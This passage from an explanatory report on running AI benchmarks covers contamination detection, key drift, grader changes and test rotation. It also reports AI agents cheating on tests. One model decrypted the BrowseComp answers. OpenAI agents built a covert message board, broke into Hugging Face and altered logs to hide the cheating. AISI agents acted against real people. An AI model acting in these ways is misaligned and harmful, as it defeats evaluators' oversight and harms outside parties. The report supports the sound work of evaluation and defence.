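Detection therefore still works after paraphrasing, but it takes about twice as many questions. Most audits would have too few, since detecting even exact copies would take more than 500. The formula may also underestimate the number needed. It did so for all nine combinations of models and texts on which Shihab and colleagues tested it directly, though those trials involved much smaller samples. The formula also requires examples that the model is known to have seen or not seen, which outsiders rarely have for a closed model.

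*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Shihab et al., 2026) tested existing detection methods on models whose training data are known. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. Some errors were false alarms, which occurred when the suspect texts differed in style or content from the comparison texts.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, makes detection harder still. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried ten detection methods on models that had trained on test questions with worked solutions. Several methods could detect this training at first, but most became less effective after reinforcement learning, even though the models still scored about 7 points too high. On models that were already good at reasoning, almost all the methods did little better than guessing.

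Detection is difficult partly because an auditor usually has only the question and the final answer, while the model may have trained on pages of worked solutions. Training on the leaked questions also made the model respond to similar unseen questions more as if it had trained on them, which reduced the difference that the methods try to measure.

Test questions can also leak into training as reinforcement-learning exercises, and NVIDIA's search found 5,878 such samples. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) explains why ordinary checks work poorly here. Earlier stages of training make particular texts more probable, but reinforcement learning rewards right answers however the model words them, so there may be no memorised text to find. This kind of exposure may also do less harm. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a short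 period of it didn't raise scores significantly.

Newer methods look for signs other than memorised wording. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) proposes removing a model's step-by-step reasoning to see whether the model can still produce the answer, which would suggest that it remembers the answer. An auditor who can see the model's probabilities needs 50–100 questions, while one who can see only whether each answer is right needs about 200–500. A very capable model may solve easy questions without writing out its reasoning, so the check should work best on problems that normally take many steps.

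An auditor who reports "no evidence of contamination" should therefore state the smallest leak the check could reliably have found. Shihab and colleagues note that their limits don't apply to direct searches of the training data, cryptographic provenance records or watermarks. For a test that decides whether a company may release a model, the auditor should ask the developer to search its training data and should check the provenance record to see who has had the items. If the record is complete and shows that an item stayed with the custodian until the model's training ended, the model can't have trained on that item, although it may have trained on something very similar.

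## When the model under test looks for the answers

A model that never trained on a test item can still find the answer during the test. This hardly mattered when a model could only read a question and reply, but an agent can search for hours, so the custodian has to keep the answer key from the model as well as its developer.

Looking something up isn't always cheating. If the 50-question geography test measures research skills, an agent that finds "Canberra" in an encyclopedia has done the task, but one that finds it in the test's answer file hasn't. Both give the same reply, so a grader that checks only the reply passes both.

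Attempts to cheat are common. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines hacking exercises where a model must find a hidden flag while obeying set rules. Every model in the analysis tried to break the rules in some runs, often by searching the internet for solutions or probing the testing software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that GPT-5.4's cheating rate was 14.1%. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability. The true rates may be higher, because the program used to detect cheating misses some of it.

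### An encrypted key with a public password

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find online. An agent needs the web to answer them, so an evaluator can't cut off its access. The published answers are encrypted, which stops people and web crawlers from coming across them by accident.

In March 2026 Anthropic rechecked its BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 4.6 working as a team of agents. An improved detection program flagged 11 problems that the original program had missed, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In nine cases, the agents came across answers that had leaked onto public web pages. In the other two, the model worked out that its question came from a test, identified the test as BrowseComp and recovered the encrypted answers.

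*Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, in The Decoder, reports that the password for the encrypted answers was in publicly accessible code, and that the model obtained all 1,266 of them. The model's web tool couldn't read the first copy of the file, but the model found another on Hugging Face.

Anyone who runs BrowseComp needs the password, so publishing it made the test easy to use. But it also meant that the encryption protected the answers only from programs that weren't looking for them. The passwords that OpenAI recommends for test files have the same weakness if test authors publish them. To keep answers from a capable agent, a custodian has to keep the password private and either run the test itself or share the password only with evaluators it trusts.

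The leaks barely changed the score. When Anthropic blocked them and reran the 11 problems, the model still solved 8, so its total fell from 1,099 correct answers (86.81%) to 1,096 (86.57%). If Anthropic had marked all 11 as wrong, the score would have been 85.94%.

Anthropic did use the stricter method for the best-scoring run with a single agent. The new program flagged three problems there, and marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Rerunning a problem gives a better estimate of what the model can do without the leak, but marking it wrong takes less compute and gives no credit for a tainted attempt. Either method is defensible if the evaluator says which it used. Anthropic did, and it also said that it hadn't rechecked the other single-agent settings.

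Getting the whole answer key made so little difference because an agent working on one question could use only one of the 1,266 answers. If agents working on different questions could share what they found, one agent that found the key could give the others all their answers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents at OpenAI found a way to share information in the summer of 2026. The company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent attacks software to obtain a flag. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had turned off safeguards used in its public products. The agents had no direct internet access, and those on separate tasks were supposed to work independently.

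OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents found flaws in an internal service for installing software. The agents used the service as a message board and a route to the internet, and some of them then broke into Hugging Face. An unreleased research model did most of this, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the main week of activity. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they found that 1,200 agents had sent 70,000 messages and that 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

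In July OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database, but by August it had established that most of the agents already had the correct flags, which were easy to work out from the test's public code. The public version of ExploitGym also checks whether an agent used the intended weakness, and the agents' messages show that they expected to fail this check. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so they could trick it.

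OpenAI's own version of the grader didn't check the method, so the break-in gained the agents nothing. It also means a flag worked out from public code would presumably have passed. ExploitGym's scores could therefore have been inflated before any agent reached Hugging Face, and an auditor who looked only at the break-in would miss that.

#### What the agents reached

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging system, according to OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The owner of that data can no longer assume it is secret, even if the public copy was online only briefly.

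Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence that the intruders had tampered with public models, datasets or apps, and confirmed that the company's published software was clean. The company was still assessing whether the breach affected customers' data. A custodian with a test on the site could use a stored hash to check whether the file had been altered, but not whether it had been copied.

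#### Who noticed

Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did, although OpenAI had seen earlier signs that its agents were misbehaving. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these included an alert from a security tool on 27 June.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
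| 27 June | A security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security investigation after the agents had overloaded the software service; it later rebuilt the service and resumed testing |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed it, without knowing which model was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
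| 19–20 July | An internal alert led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed this publicly |

The people who led OpenAI's response on 5 July didn't know about the message board. Rebuilding the service happened to erase it, but the agents had set up a new one by 8 July.

#### What changed afterwards

Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It also improved its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes. OpenAI deactivated the research model and began moving risky tests to more isolated machines. When it tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools, it now requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

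OpenAI is also training its models to stop or report the problem when a task is broken or impossible, instead of looking for a way around it. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Custodians can help by confirming that every task has a solution, though this may be difficult for a test at the limit of what experts can do.

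UK AISI had an incident of its own later in July. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of hacking exercises in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. Some instructions were faulty and led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution, but agents also broke the rules when they had everything they needed.

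One agent left public messages for others working on the same exercise. Later agents found the messages and reused the first agent's accounts and materials. Running each agent on a separate machine therefore doesn't keep runs independent if the agents can all reach the same public websites.

### Recognising a public test

The two BrowseComp searches began when the model recognised that it was taking a test. Models seem to recognise public tests more often than private ones. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) found that its model often remarked on being tested when taking public benchmarks. Kili Technology's *What Meta's Muse Spark Report Reveals About LLM Benchmarks* gives the report's rates as 19.8% of samples on public tests and 2.0% on internal ones. Kili sells private evaluations, so it has an interest in the comparison, but Meta made the measurements.

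Publication may not explain the whole tenfold gap. Public and internal tests can differ in subject and format, and a model can recognize a multiple-choice question as a test even if it has never seen that question. Kili cites a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one transcript from a test and one from ordinary use, could pick out the test more than four times in five. The cues included formal wording and grading tools. Meta's rates also include only the cases in which the model's output mentioned a possible test, so actual recognition could be more common on both kinds of test.

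A model that recognises a test may still behave normally. Meta checked 20 evaluations for changes in behaviour and found evidence of them in three, mostly external tests with public materials. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to release the model. On Meta's internal tests of dangerous capabilities, the model almost never mentioned being tested, and Meta found too little evidence to conclude that it was deliberately underperforming. Meta acknowledges that a sophisticated enough model could make its results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out.

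In a refusal audit, a model that is more cautious when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Keeping the prompts private removes one clue that it is being tested, and writing them like real users' messages, with typos and missing details, removes others. Kili also cites research in which dampening a model's internal signal that it is being tested made the model behave more as it does in ordinary use. Dampening the signal requires access to the model's weights, which most outside auditors don't have.

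Even if a model recognises a private test as a test, it has no public paper, code or answer file to look for. This benefit of privacy is more dependable than the chance that the model won't notice it is being tested.

### Which defences held

Keeping the answer key off the internet isn't enough if the model can reach the internet indirectly. OpenAI had blocked direct access, but the agents took over the software service, which could get online. A custodian should assume that a model skilled at hacking can reach anything connected to its machine, including private storage at an outside host. At UK AISI, a model given a misconfigured, impossible task ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. The attempt failed, but AISI says it could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure. OpenAI was still introducing its stronger isolation in August, so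 we can't infer much from the July incident about how well it will work.

In a hacking test, the flag has to be inside the environment the model attacks. Creating a new random flag for each run would stop agents from working it out from public code, but not from stealing it by a forbidden route.

A blocklist prevents an agent from opening known leaks. Anthropic used one in the BrowseComp case, but answers still got through in 11 problems. A blocklist can include only the leaks that someone has found, and a new copy can appear at any time. Anthropic updated the list and reran those problems with the known leaks blocked. Anthropic also published its blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam so that other evaluators can block the same pages. Evaluators can instead limit the agent to a saved collection of web pages, as in an enclave, after removing the answers from it.

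Transcript review caught the BrowseComp cases, but only on the second attempt. A spot check would probably have missed the worst ones, just as it would probably miss a few altered answers in a long key. If two of 1,266 transcripts show a model recovering the answer key, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has only a 15% chance of seeing either. A program therefore has to check every transcript, and people can then read the ones it flags and a sample of the rest. UK AISI manually reads transcripts for all its published capability results. To the best of its knowledge, cheating has not inflated them, but it can't rule out cheating it missed.

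Asking the model whether it cheated is much less reliable. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often wrote no reasoning about the forbidden action. OpenAI is more optimistic about monitoring written reasoning. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI made this estimate after the incident, when it already knew what to look for, so the system may do worse on a new kind of cheating.

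Transcripts are also evidence that a model may try to alter. METR and Redwood found that the agents had put a lot of work into changing logs of their actions to hide signs of cheating. OpenAI could still give the investigators about 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning, so the agents evidently hadn't destroyed all the evidence. An evaluator should record every action on a system the agent can't write to, and compare that record with the logs the agent can change.

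Marking on a separate machine also lets the custodian keep the answer key offline until the run ends, so the model can't get it during the test. This wouldn't have helped with BrowseComp, whose answers were already public, or with ExploitGym, where agents could work out the flags themselves. It is probably the strongest of these defences for a private test with written answers, but neither case tested it.

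A grader can also check how the model got its answer, as the public version of ExploitGym does. The July incident doesn't show whether this check works against agents that falsify their logs, because OpenAI's version left it out. An evaluator that adds such a check should keep the details private, since the agents had read the public code and planned around it.

Live monitoring might have limited the damage in both July incidents. OpenAI's reasoning monitors weren't running on the tests involved. UK AISI relied on general security monitoring, which flagged the unauthorised actions on 28 July, three days after they began. Its staff then stopped every run within an hour. The institute now requires a specific reason for allowing internet access and is adding monitors that can block forbidden actions during a test.

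An evaluator under pressure to publish may not have enough time for review. Cheating can also be so widespread that the score means little, and AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator should therefore hold back the score until the review is finished, then publish the number of flagged runs and the score with those runs marked wrong. If marking those runs wrong moves the score across the audit's threshold, the evaluator should repeat the test with new items before anyone relies on the result.

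## Updating, rotating and replacing the test

A test can need new items even if no one has cheated on it. Some answers go out of date, each run may reveal the questions to another developer, and models improve until nearly all get top marks. The custodian can repair items, replace them or retire the whole test. Any of these makes new scores harder to compare with old ones.

### How answer keys go out of date

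SelfAware, a test published in 2023, includes the question of which country has the most people. Its answer key still lists China, although India has since overtaken it. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for outdated answers like this in five popular tests of factual knowledge. They picked out the questions whose answers can change, had a program search the web for current answers, and compared these with the keys. By July 2025, 24% to 64% of the keys' answers to these questions were out of date, depending on the test.

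These percentages apply only to questions whose answers can change. If those make up a tenth of a test and 30% of them are out of date, 3% of the key is wrong. Some of the apparent drift is probably search error, since the program's answers matched its evidence in only about 90% of a sample that people checked. The 64% figure is for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. A coin toss would contradict the key only half the time, so it is hard to believe that nearly two-thirds of the answers had really flipped.

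Drift lowers the scores of well-informed models the most. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 17–24% of the questions whose answers can change, compared with 9–15% for Llama 2, an older model. A custodian can reduce the problem by putting a date in the question ("Which country had the most people in January 2023?") or by recording when each answer should be rechecked.

Software can go out of date within months. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands on a computer. People and language models reviewed the tasks before release, and the makers also tried to cheat on them. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues still had to repair 28 of the tasks for version 2.1 (*Benchmarks as Software*, 2026). Twelve of these, 13% of the whole test, had broken because a software package, online service or web page had changed. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2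 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two AI models, lists nine Terminal-Bench tasks with this problem and mentions a SWE-bench Verified task whose tests need a web page that now blocks access.

This kind of drift is easy to detect because each Terminal-Bench task comes with a correct solution, which the custodian can run to see whether it still passes. Language models that reviewed the tasks were less dependable, and the cheaper ones agreed poorly on which tasks had drifted (kappa of 0.21–0.41). A custodian should therefore run every reference solution before each audit. It can also store copies of the outside software, but an agent that does well with a frozen copy from 2025 may struggle with the current version.

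Safety policies also change, and a reference solution won't reveal that. Suppose a refusal audit has 500 prompts and a pass mark of 99%, and a revised policy now allows general answers to 10 of the prompts. A system that follows the new policy perfectly will answer those 10, score 98% and fail. When a policy changes, someone has to reread every grading criterion that depends on it.

### When a new model does the grading

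Model graders drift because developers keep replacing them. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The marks shifted between the older and newer model in all five same-company pairings, by up to 133 points. One grader also became unavailable during the study because its provider had restricted access to it as an old model.

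Newer graders are not always stricter by a fixed amount, so an auditor can't easily correct for a version change. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient but better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones. The new Gemma may have been slightly stricter. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it still wrote specific comments on each one.

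The average change in Mistral's scores would have hidden this failure. Zhang and Yang instead suggest a check of about 200 gradings before a new grader marks anything important:

| What the check finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Nearly all outputs get the same score | Don't use the new grader |
| The order of the outputs changes by more than it does when one grader marks them twice | Mark all the saved outputs again with the new grader |
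| Scores move up or down but the order holds | Convert the old scores to the new scale |

The researchers settled the exact thresholds after seeing some of their data, and have since tried them on only two other pairs of graders. The check also has to use the same kind of material as the audit, because the new Mistral could still tell good work from bad when it reviewed code.

If the order changes, the auditor needs golden labels to find out which grader is right, because the newer one may not be. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successively larger Qwen models and successive releases from the company MiniMax. Only one step, from the smallest Qwen model to the next, produced a robust improvement.

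Human-marked examples can correct a general shift. In Sunkavalli's study, they almost eliminated the 133-point change, but graders still disagreed about individual essays. Regularly re-marking a fixed set of 20 essays would have caught four of the five shifts. Catching the smallest would have taken about 100 essays.

### Rotating the questions

Repairs keep a test correct but don't restore its secrecy, so custodians also rotate the items, replacing them on a schedule or whenever they suspect a leak.

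LiveBench, a general test of language models, regularly adds questions from recent sources. LiveCodeBench keeps adding programming problems and publishes them in numbered releases. If an evaluator uses only problems that appeared after a model's training ended, the model can't have trained on them. But a model that can search the web may still find them during the test, since the sources are public. Buchanan and colleagues point out that adding new tasks doesn't fix old ones that break. They recommend numbered releases for repairs too, with a fingerprint of each task and a public list of changes.

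Other tests are split into sets with different levels of secrecy. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, has public, semi-private and private sets. It uses the semi-private set to test models that run on companies' own servers, where the companies could in principle record the puzzles, and keeps the private set for competition entries that run offline. AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, has public practice prompts, hidden prompts for official scores, and the reserve set used in the Gemini test.

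The rotation schedule determines how many items a custodian needs. Suppose a test has 500 items in use and the custodian replaces the oldest fifth every three months. No item stays in use for more than 15 months, and the custodian needs 400 new items a year. If the custodian replaced a random fifth each time instead, about a third of the original items would still be in use after 15 months (0.8⁵). A single leak could expose all 500 items, so the custodian should keep at least another 500 in reserve.

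Reserve items have not been piloted, because no model has seen them, so some will turn out to be faulty when they come into use. They can also go out of date in storage. It helps to write all the items together, have experts check every one, and then choose at random which to use first. The first set and its replacements should then be about equally difficult.

### Exams for one use only

Some evaluators use a test once and then publish it. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes ArxivRoll, which is designed to produce a new test every six months from recent papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. A program turns passages from these papers into questions that require the model to put sentences in order, fill in missing sentences or choose what comes next. After the evaluation, the organisers release the questions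 and mark them as expired.

Because a program writes the questions, new ones take little effort to produce. When Liang and colleagues generated a test 32 times from the same papers, a small Llama model's scores had a standard deviation of less than one point. But the questions test only a narrow skill. The resulting rankings correlated with Chatbot Arena's at 0.61 to 0.76, which may be enough to compare models roughly but not to decide whether one is safe. An agent with web access could also look up the original paper.

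*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes a stricter exam, modelled on the school olympiads in mathematics and programming. The organisers would publish the rules and the allowed resources in advance, but keep the tasks and their types secret. Developers would have to commit to one version of a model before the exam. The organisers would publish a hash of the encrypted tasks, run every model under the same conditions, and release the tasks and marking code afterwards. If they found a marking bug, they would disclose it, fix it and rerun every model.

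This would prevent a developer from testing 27 variants and reporting only the best, and it would make leaks after the exam harmless. But if a company runs its model on its own servers, the organisers still need a way to confirm that it hasn't switched versions. Secret task types also suit a general exam better than a safety audit, which has to cover particular dangers. And a test of weapons knowledge should stay unpublished even after the exam.

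First Proof already does much of this for research mathematics, with ten problems in its October round. Each round needs new, unpublished problems and many hours of experts' time, so the method best suits occasional, important decisions.

### Comparing scores from different versions

When a test changes, a higher score may mean a better model or an easier test. The usual way to tell is to run several *anchor models* on both versions. Suppose they average 70% on the old version and 64% on the new one. The new version seems to be 6 points harder, so a model that scores 68% on it would probably have scored about 74% on the old one:

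$$68 + (70 - 64) = 74$$

This simple correction doesn't work near the top of the scale, where it would turn a new score of 95% into 101%. Statisticians avoid this by converting each score $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, before making the correction. The anchors' averages then differ by 0.27, so 68% becomes 73.6% and 95% becomes 96.1%.

Both methods go wrong if the anchor models trained on the old questions. Suppose the two versions are equally hard, but leaks raised the anchors' average on the old one from 64% to 70%. The correction would then wrongly add 6 points to a new model's score. Anchors whose training ended before the old test appeared would avoid this, though they may be too weak to be very useful. An auditor also needs to keep access to its anchors, which is easier if their weights are public.

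#### When models don't all shift together

A change in the test can also help some models more than others. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions of Terminal-Bench and found the line that best fits the results:

$$\text{new score} = 2.1 + 1.04 \times \text{old score}$$

An agent that scored 50% on the old version should therefore score about 54% on the new one. But Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, scored more than 7 points above the line, and the two weakest agents scored lower than before. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so repairing them mainly helped agents good enough to solve them. No agent moved more than three places in the ranking, but an error of 7 points could easily change the result of an audit with a pass mark.

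Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, found a similar problem with METR's time horizon, which estimates how long people take to do tasks that a model can complete half the time. Among the seven models with results on both versions 1.0 and 1.1, if one model's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was typically about 2.3 times the other's on the new one. Old results therefore can't be converted correctly to the new version by multiplying them all by the same number.

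Seven models are too few to measure such a difference precisely. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure from a constant shift would take 23 to 31 models, assuming the data are as noisy as those he used. Whether the shift looks constant also depends on the scale. Between MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, the shift looks roughly constant in log-odds, but in plain percentages a 10-point gap becomes about 13 points.

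#### Putting models and questions on one scale

Psychologists have a more general method, *item response theory*, which estimates each question's difficulty along with each test-taker's ability. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses a common version of it:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, $a$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and $c$ is the chance of guessing correctly. On a question with four options, a model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of being right. Once the auditor has estimated $a$, $b$ and $c$ for each question on one scale, models can take different questions and still get comparable ability scores.

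The two versions can be put on that scale only if they have something in common. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* uses models that have answered every question. *Growing Pains* keeps some old questions as anchors and holds their estimated values fixed as the test grows, because recalculating them would change the scale and make past results incomparable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts results from many tests on one scale.

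Anchor questions have to stay in use longer than the others, so they are more likely to leak. Newer models that have seen them will look more able than they are. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, also warn that AI test data often differ from the human exam data for which statisticians developed these methods.

The test conditions also have to stay the same. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one set of supporting software than with another. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed the model up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared, which suggests the main difference was speed. An auditor who changed the time limit along with the questions might mistake the effect of the new limit for a change in difficulty.

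An auditor should report the actual score and test version next to any converted score. If the conversion could change the verdict, the auditor should rerun the older model on the new version instead. If that model is no longer available, it may be impossible to say which model is better.

### Whether secrecy keeps a test useful

A test is *saturated* when the best models all score near the top and it can no longer separate them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, measured this for 60 tests of language models. They compared the best score, $s_1$, with the fifth best, $s_5$:

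$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

$S$ is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. Twenty-nine of the 60 tests had an $S$ of at least 0.7, which the study counts as high saturation.

That result depends heavily on how the study measured uncertainty. To prevent a few huge tests from dominating, it treated a test of $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the best model scores 92% on 10,000 questions and the fifth best scores 88%. By ordinary statistics, the gap is more than nine times its standard error, so $S$ is practically zero. The study's method treats the test as having 100 questions and gives an $S$ of about 0.41, which counts as moderate saturation. Using the true number of questions keeps the tests in much the same order, but only 18% of them stay in the same saturation category.

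The study also found no meaningful difference between public and private tests, and concluded that privacy doesn't prevent saturation. That conclusion is plausible, since models can master a subject without having seen the test, but only four of the 60 tests were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true share among private tests could be from about 7% to 93%.

High scores from every model would not be a reason to publish an answer key. Secrecy is meant to stop models from scoring well by memorising answers. If every model does well on a test that has stayed secret, they may simply be good at the task.

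Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in the study's combined analysis. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because they can detect smaller differences. Expert-curated tests were also less saturated than others of a similar age. In a simple comparison by age, the trend wasn't statistically significant: 43% of tests less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old.

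Saturation matters less to an auditor who only needs to know whether a model passes. If all the leading models refuse 99.9% of harmful prompts, a refusal test can't rank them, but it can still catch a new model that refuses only 90%. But when every new model gets nearly full marks on a test of dangerous abilities, the test can no longer show that any of them is below the level of concern, and the auditor needs a harder one.

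### Tests with no stored answer

FrontierMath Open Problems has no answer key to steal, because it consists of mathematical problems that were unsolved when Epoch AI chose them. It started with 14 problems and had grown to 50 by the end of July 2026. Each comes with a *verifier*, a program that checks a proposed solution. One problem asked for a polynomial with a particular kind of symmetry. Mathematicians had tried and failed to find one, but a computer could quickly check any candidate.

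This means trusting the verifier instead of an answer key. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the organisation tests verifiers on similar problems with known solutions and reviews their code. Even so, its change log for the test shows that it removed two problems in July because their verifiers might have rejected correct solutions. A verifier can also wrongly accept something that isn't the discovery the mathematician had in mind.

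Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems can't be solved in the required form, so a failed attempt reveals little about a model. A verifier can only confirm that an object has the right properties, not rule out that one exists.

Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, though so far only OpenAI has. Repeated use reveals much less than repeated scoring on an ordinary test, because a pass should mean a real discovery. But a developer could search for a false solution that the verifier accepts. Epoch AI requires buyers to report any success to it and to the mathematician who contributed the problem, which lets an expert examine the solution.

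Once someone solves a problem, Epoch retires it, since later models could look up the solution. It isn't always clear whether a human or an AI deserves the credit. A team of mathematicians working with AI found the polynomial in August, and one of them said that nobody could clearly separate the human and AI contributions. Epoch first recorded this as a human solution. In September it introduced a "human + AI" label for cases in which AI was essential but didn't work alone.

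#### Checking formal proofs

FrontierMath Erdős uses one checker for all its problems instead of a separate program for each. A model has to write a proof in Lean, which a program called Comparator then checks in an isolated software container. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the tricks this blocks, such as redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivially true, or proving a different statement that looks similar. Comparator therefore requires the statement and every definition behind it to match the original exactly. The auditor still has to trust Comparator, the container, and Lean's *kernel*, the small core program that checks each step.

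The auditor also has to trust the problem statements, because even a perfect checker can't determine which meaning of an ambiguous word was intended. In an earlier project, an AI system worked on an Erdős problem about the "density" of a set of numbers. "Density" has several technical meanings, and the system disproved the claim under one and proved it under another. The claim is still open under a third, and the checker can't establish which one Erdős meant.

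FrontierMath Erdős took 50 of its 68 statements from an existing public library. An AI system translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of Erdős problems, reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) said that errors were possible and that the organisation was seeking further expert review.

Writing a formal proof can be much harder than finding an ordinary one. The announcement cites OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem, another Erdős question. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A low score may therefore reflect the difficulty of formalising a proof as well as a lack of mathematical ability. The score also depends on the budget. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems in the official run, which cost about $20,000. It solved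 three more in further attempts with larger budgets and other changes, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

Contamination also returns as people and models publish solutions. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. No model that Epoch AI had tested could have trained on these solutions, because the latest published training-data cutoff among those models was in June. For later models, Epoch AI suggests leaving out problems solved before a model's training ended and comparing all models on the rest.

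That is fair, but it will make the test less informative. If a future model's training data include all 17 solutions, 51 problems will remain. All the models tested by 29 October would score zero on those, because the 17 include every problem that any of them had solved. The remaining problems are also probably harder than average, so the test may soon need new ones.

### When to retire a test

Akhtar and colleagues recommend that test makers decide how they will revise or retire a test when they design it. Otherwise a custodian may hang on to a popular test that brings in money, or drop one that embarrasses an important customer. These rules could serve as a starting point:

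| Problem | Keep the test if | Retire it if |
|---|---|---|
| Items have leaked | The reserve set can replace them | The reserve has run out, or items leak faster than people can write new ones |
| The key contains errors or has drifted | Experts can correct it before the next audit | Disputed answers could still change the verdict |
| The best models all score the same | The audit only needs a pass mark, or new items can separate them | Even a system known to be weak or unsafe passes |
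| The software or grader no longer works | A replacement gives the same results on saved outputs | Nobody can get the reference solutions to pass |
| People use the AI system differently | New items can cover the new uses | Most items test something users no longer need |

A custodian should look for errors in a test before concluding that it is saturated. Cruz and Aji describe a cleaned version of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a large Llama model made the same number of errors on the original, but on the cleaned version Llama made eight times as many as Claude. The faulty questions had hidden a real difference between the models, so correcting them was better than discarding the test. The case for retiring SWE-bench Verified was stronger because it had leaked as well as containing flawed tests.

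If possible, the custodian should run the old and new tests on the same models before closing the old one, because some of those models may not be available later. It should also publish the date and reason for each removal, as Epoch does for Open Problems.

After a test is retired, someone still has to keep the final answer key, its published hash, the provenance record and the saved outputs, because people may question an old audit years later. Publishing the questions lets outsiders check past results and gives developers practice material. Questions that could help someone build a weapon should stay secret, and contractors should delete their copies.

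## What labs and evaluators do, and how to judge it

Anyone who questions an old audit or wants to rely on a new one depends mostly on what the developer and the evaluator chose to publish. With each new model, a developer usually releases a *system card*, a report on how it tested the model and what it found. In recent cards, Anthropic and OpenAI explain in some detail how they stop models from looking up answers, but they rarely mention who can open the answer keys to their in-house tests.

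### Blocked sites and training leaks

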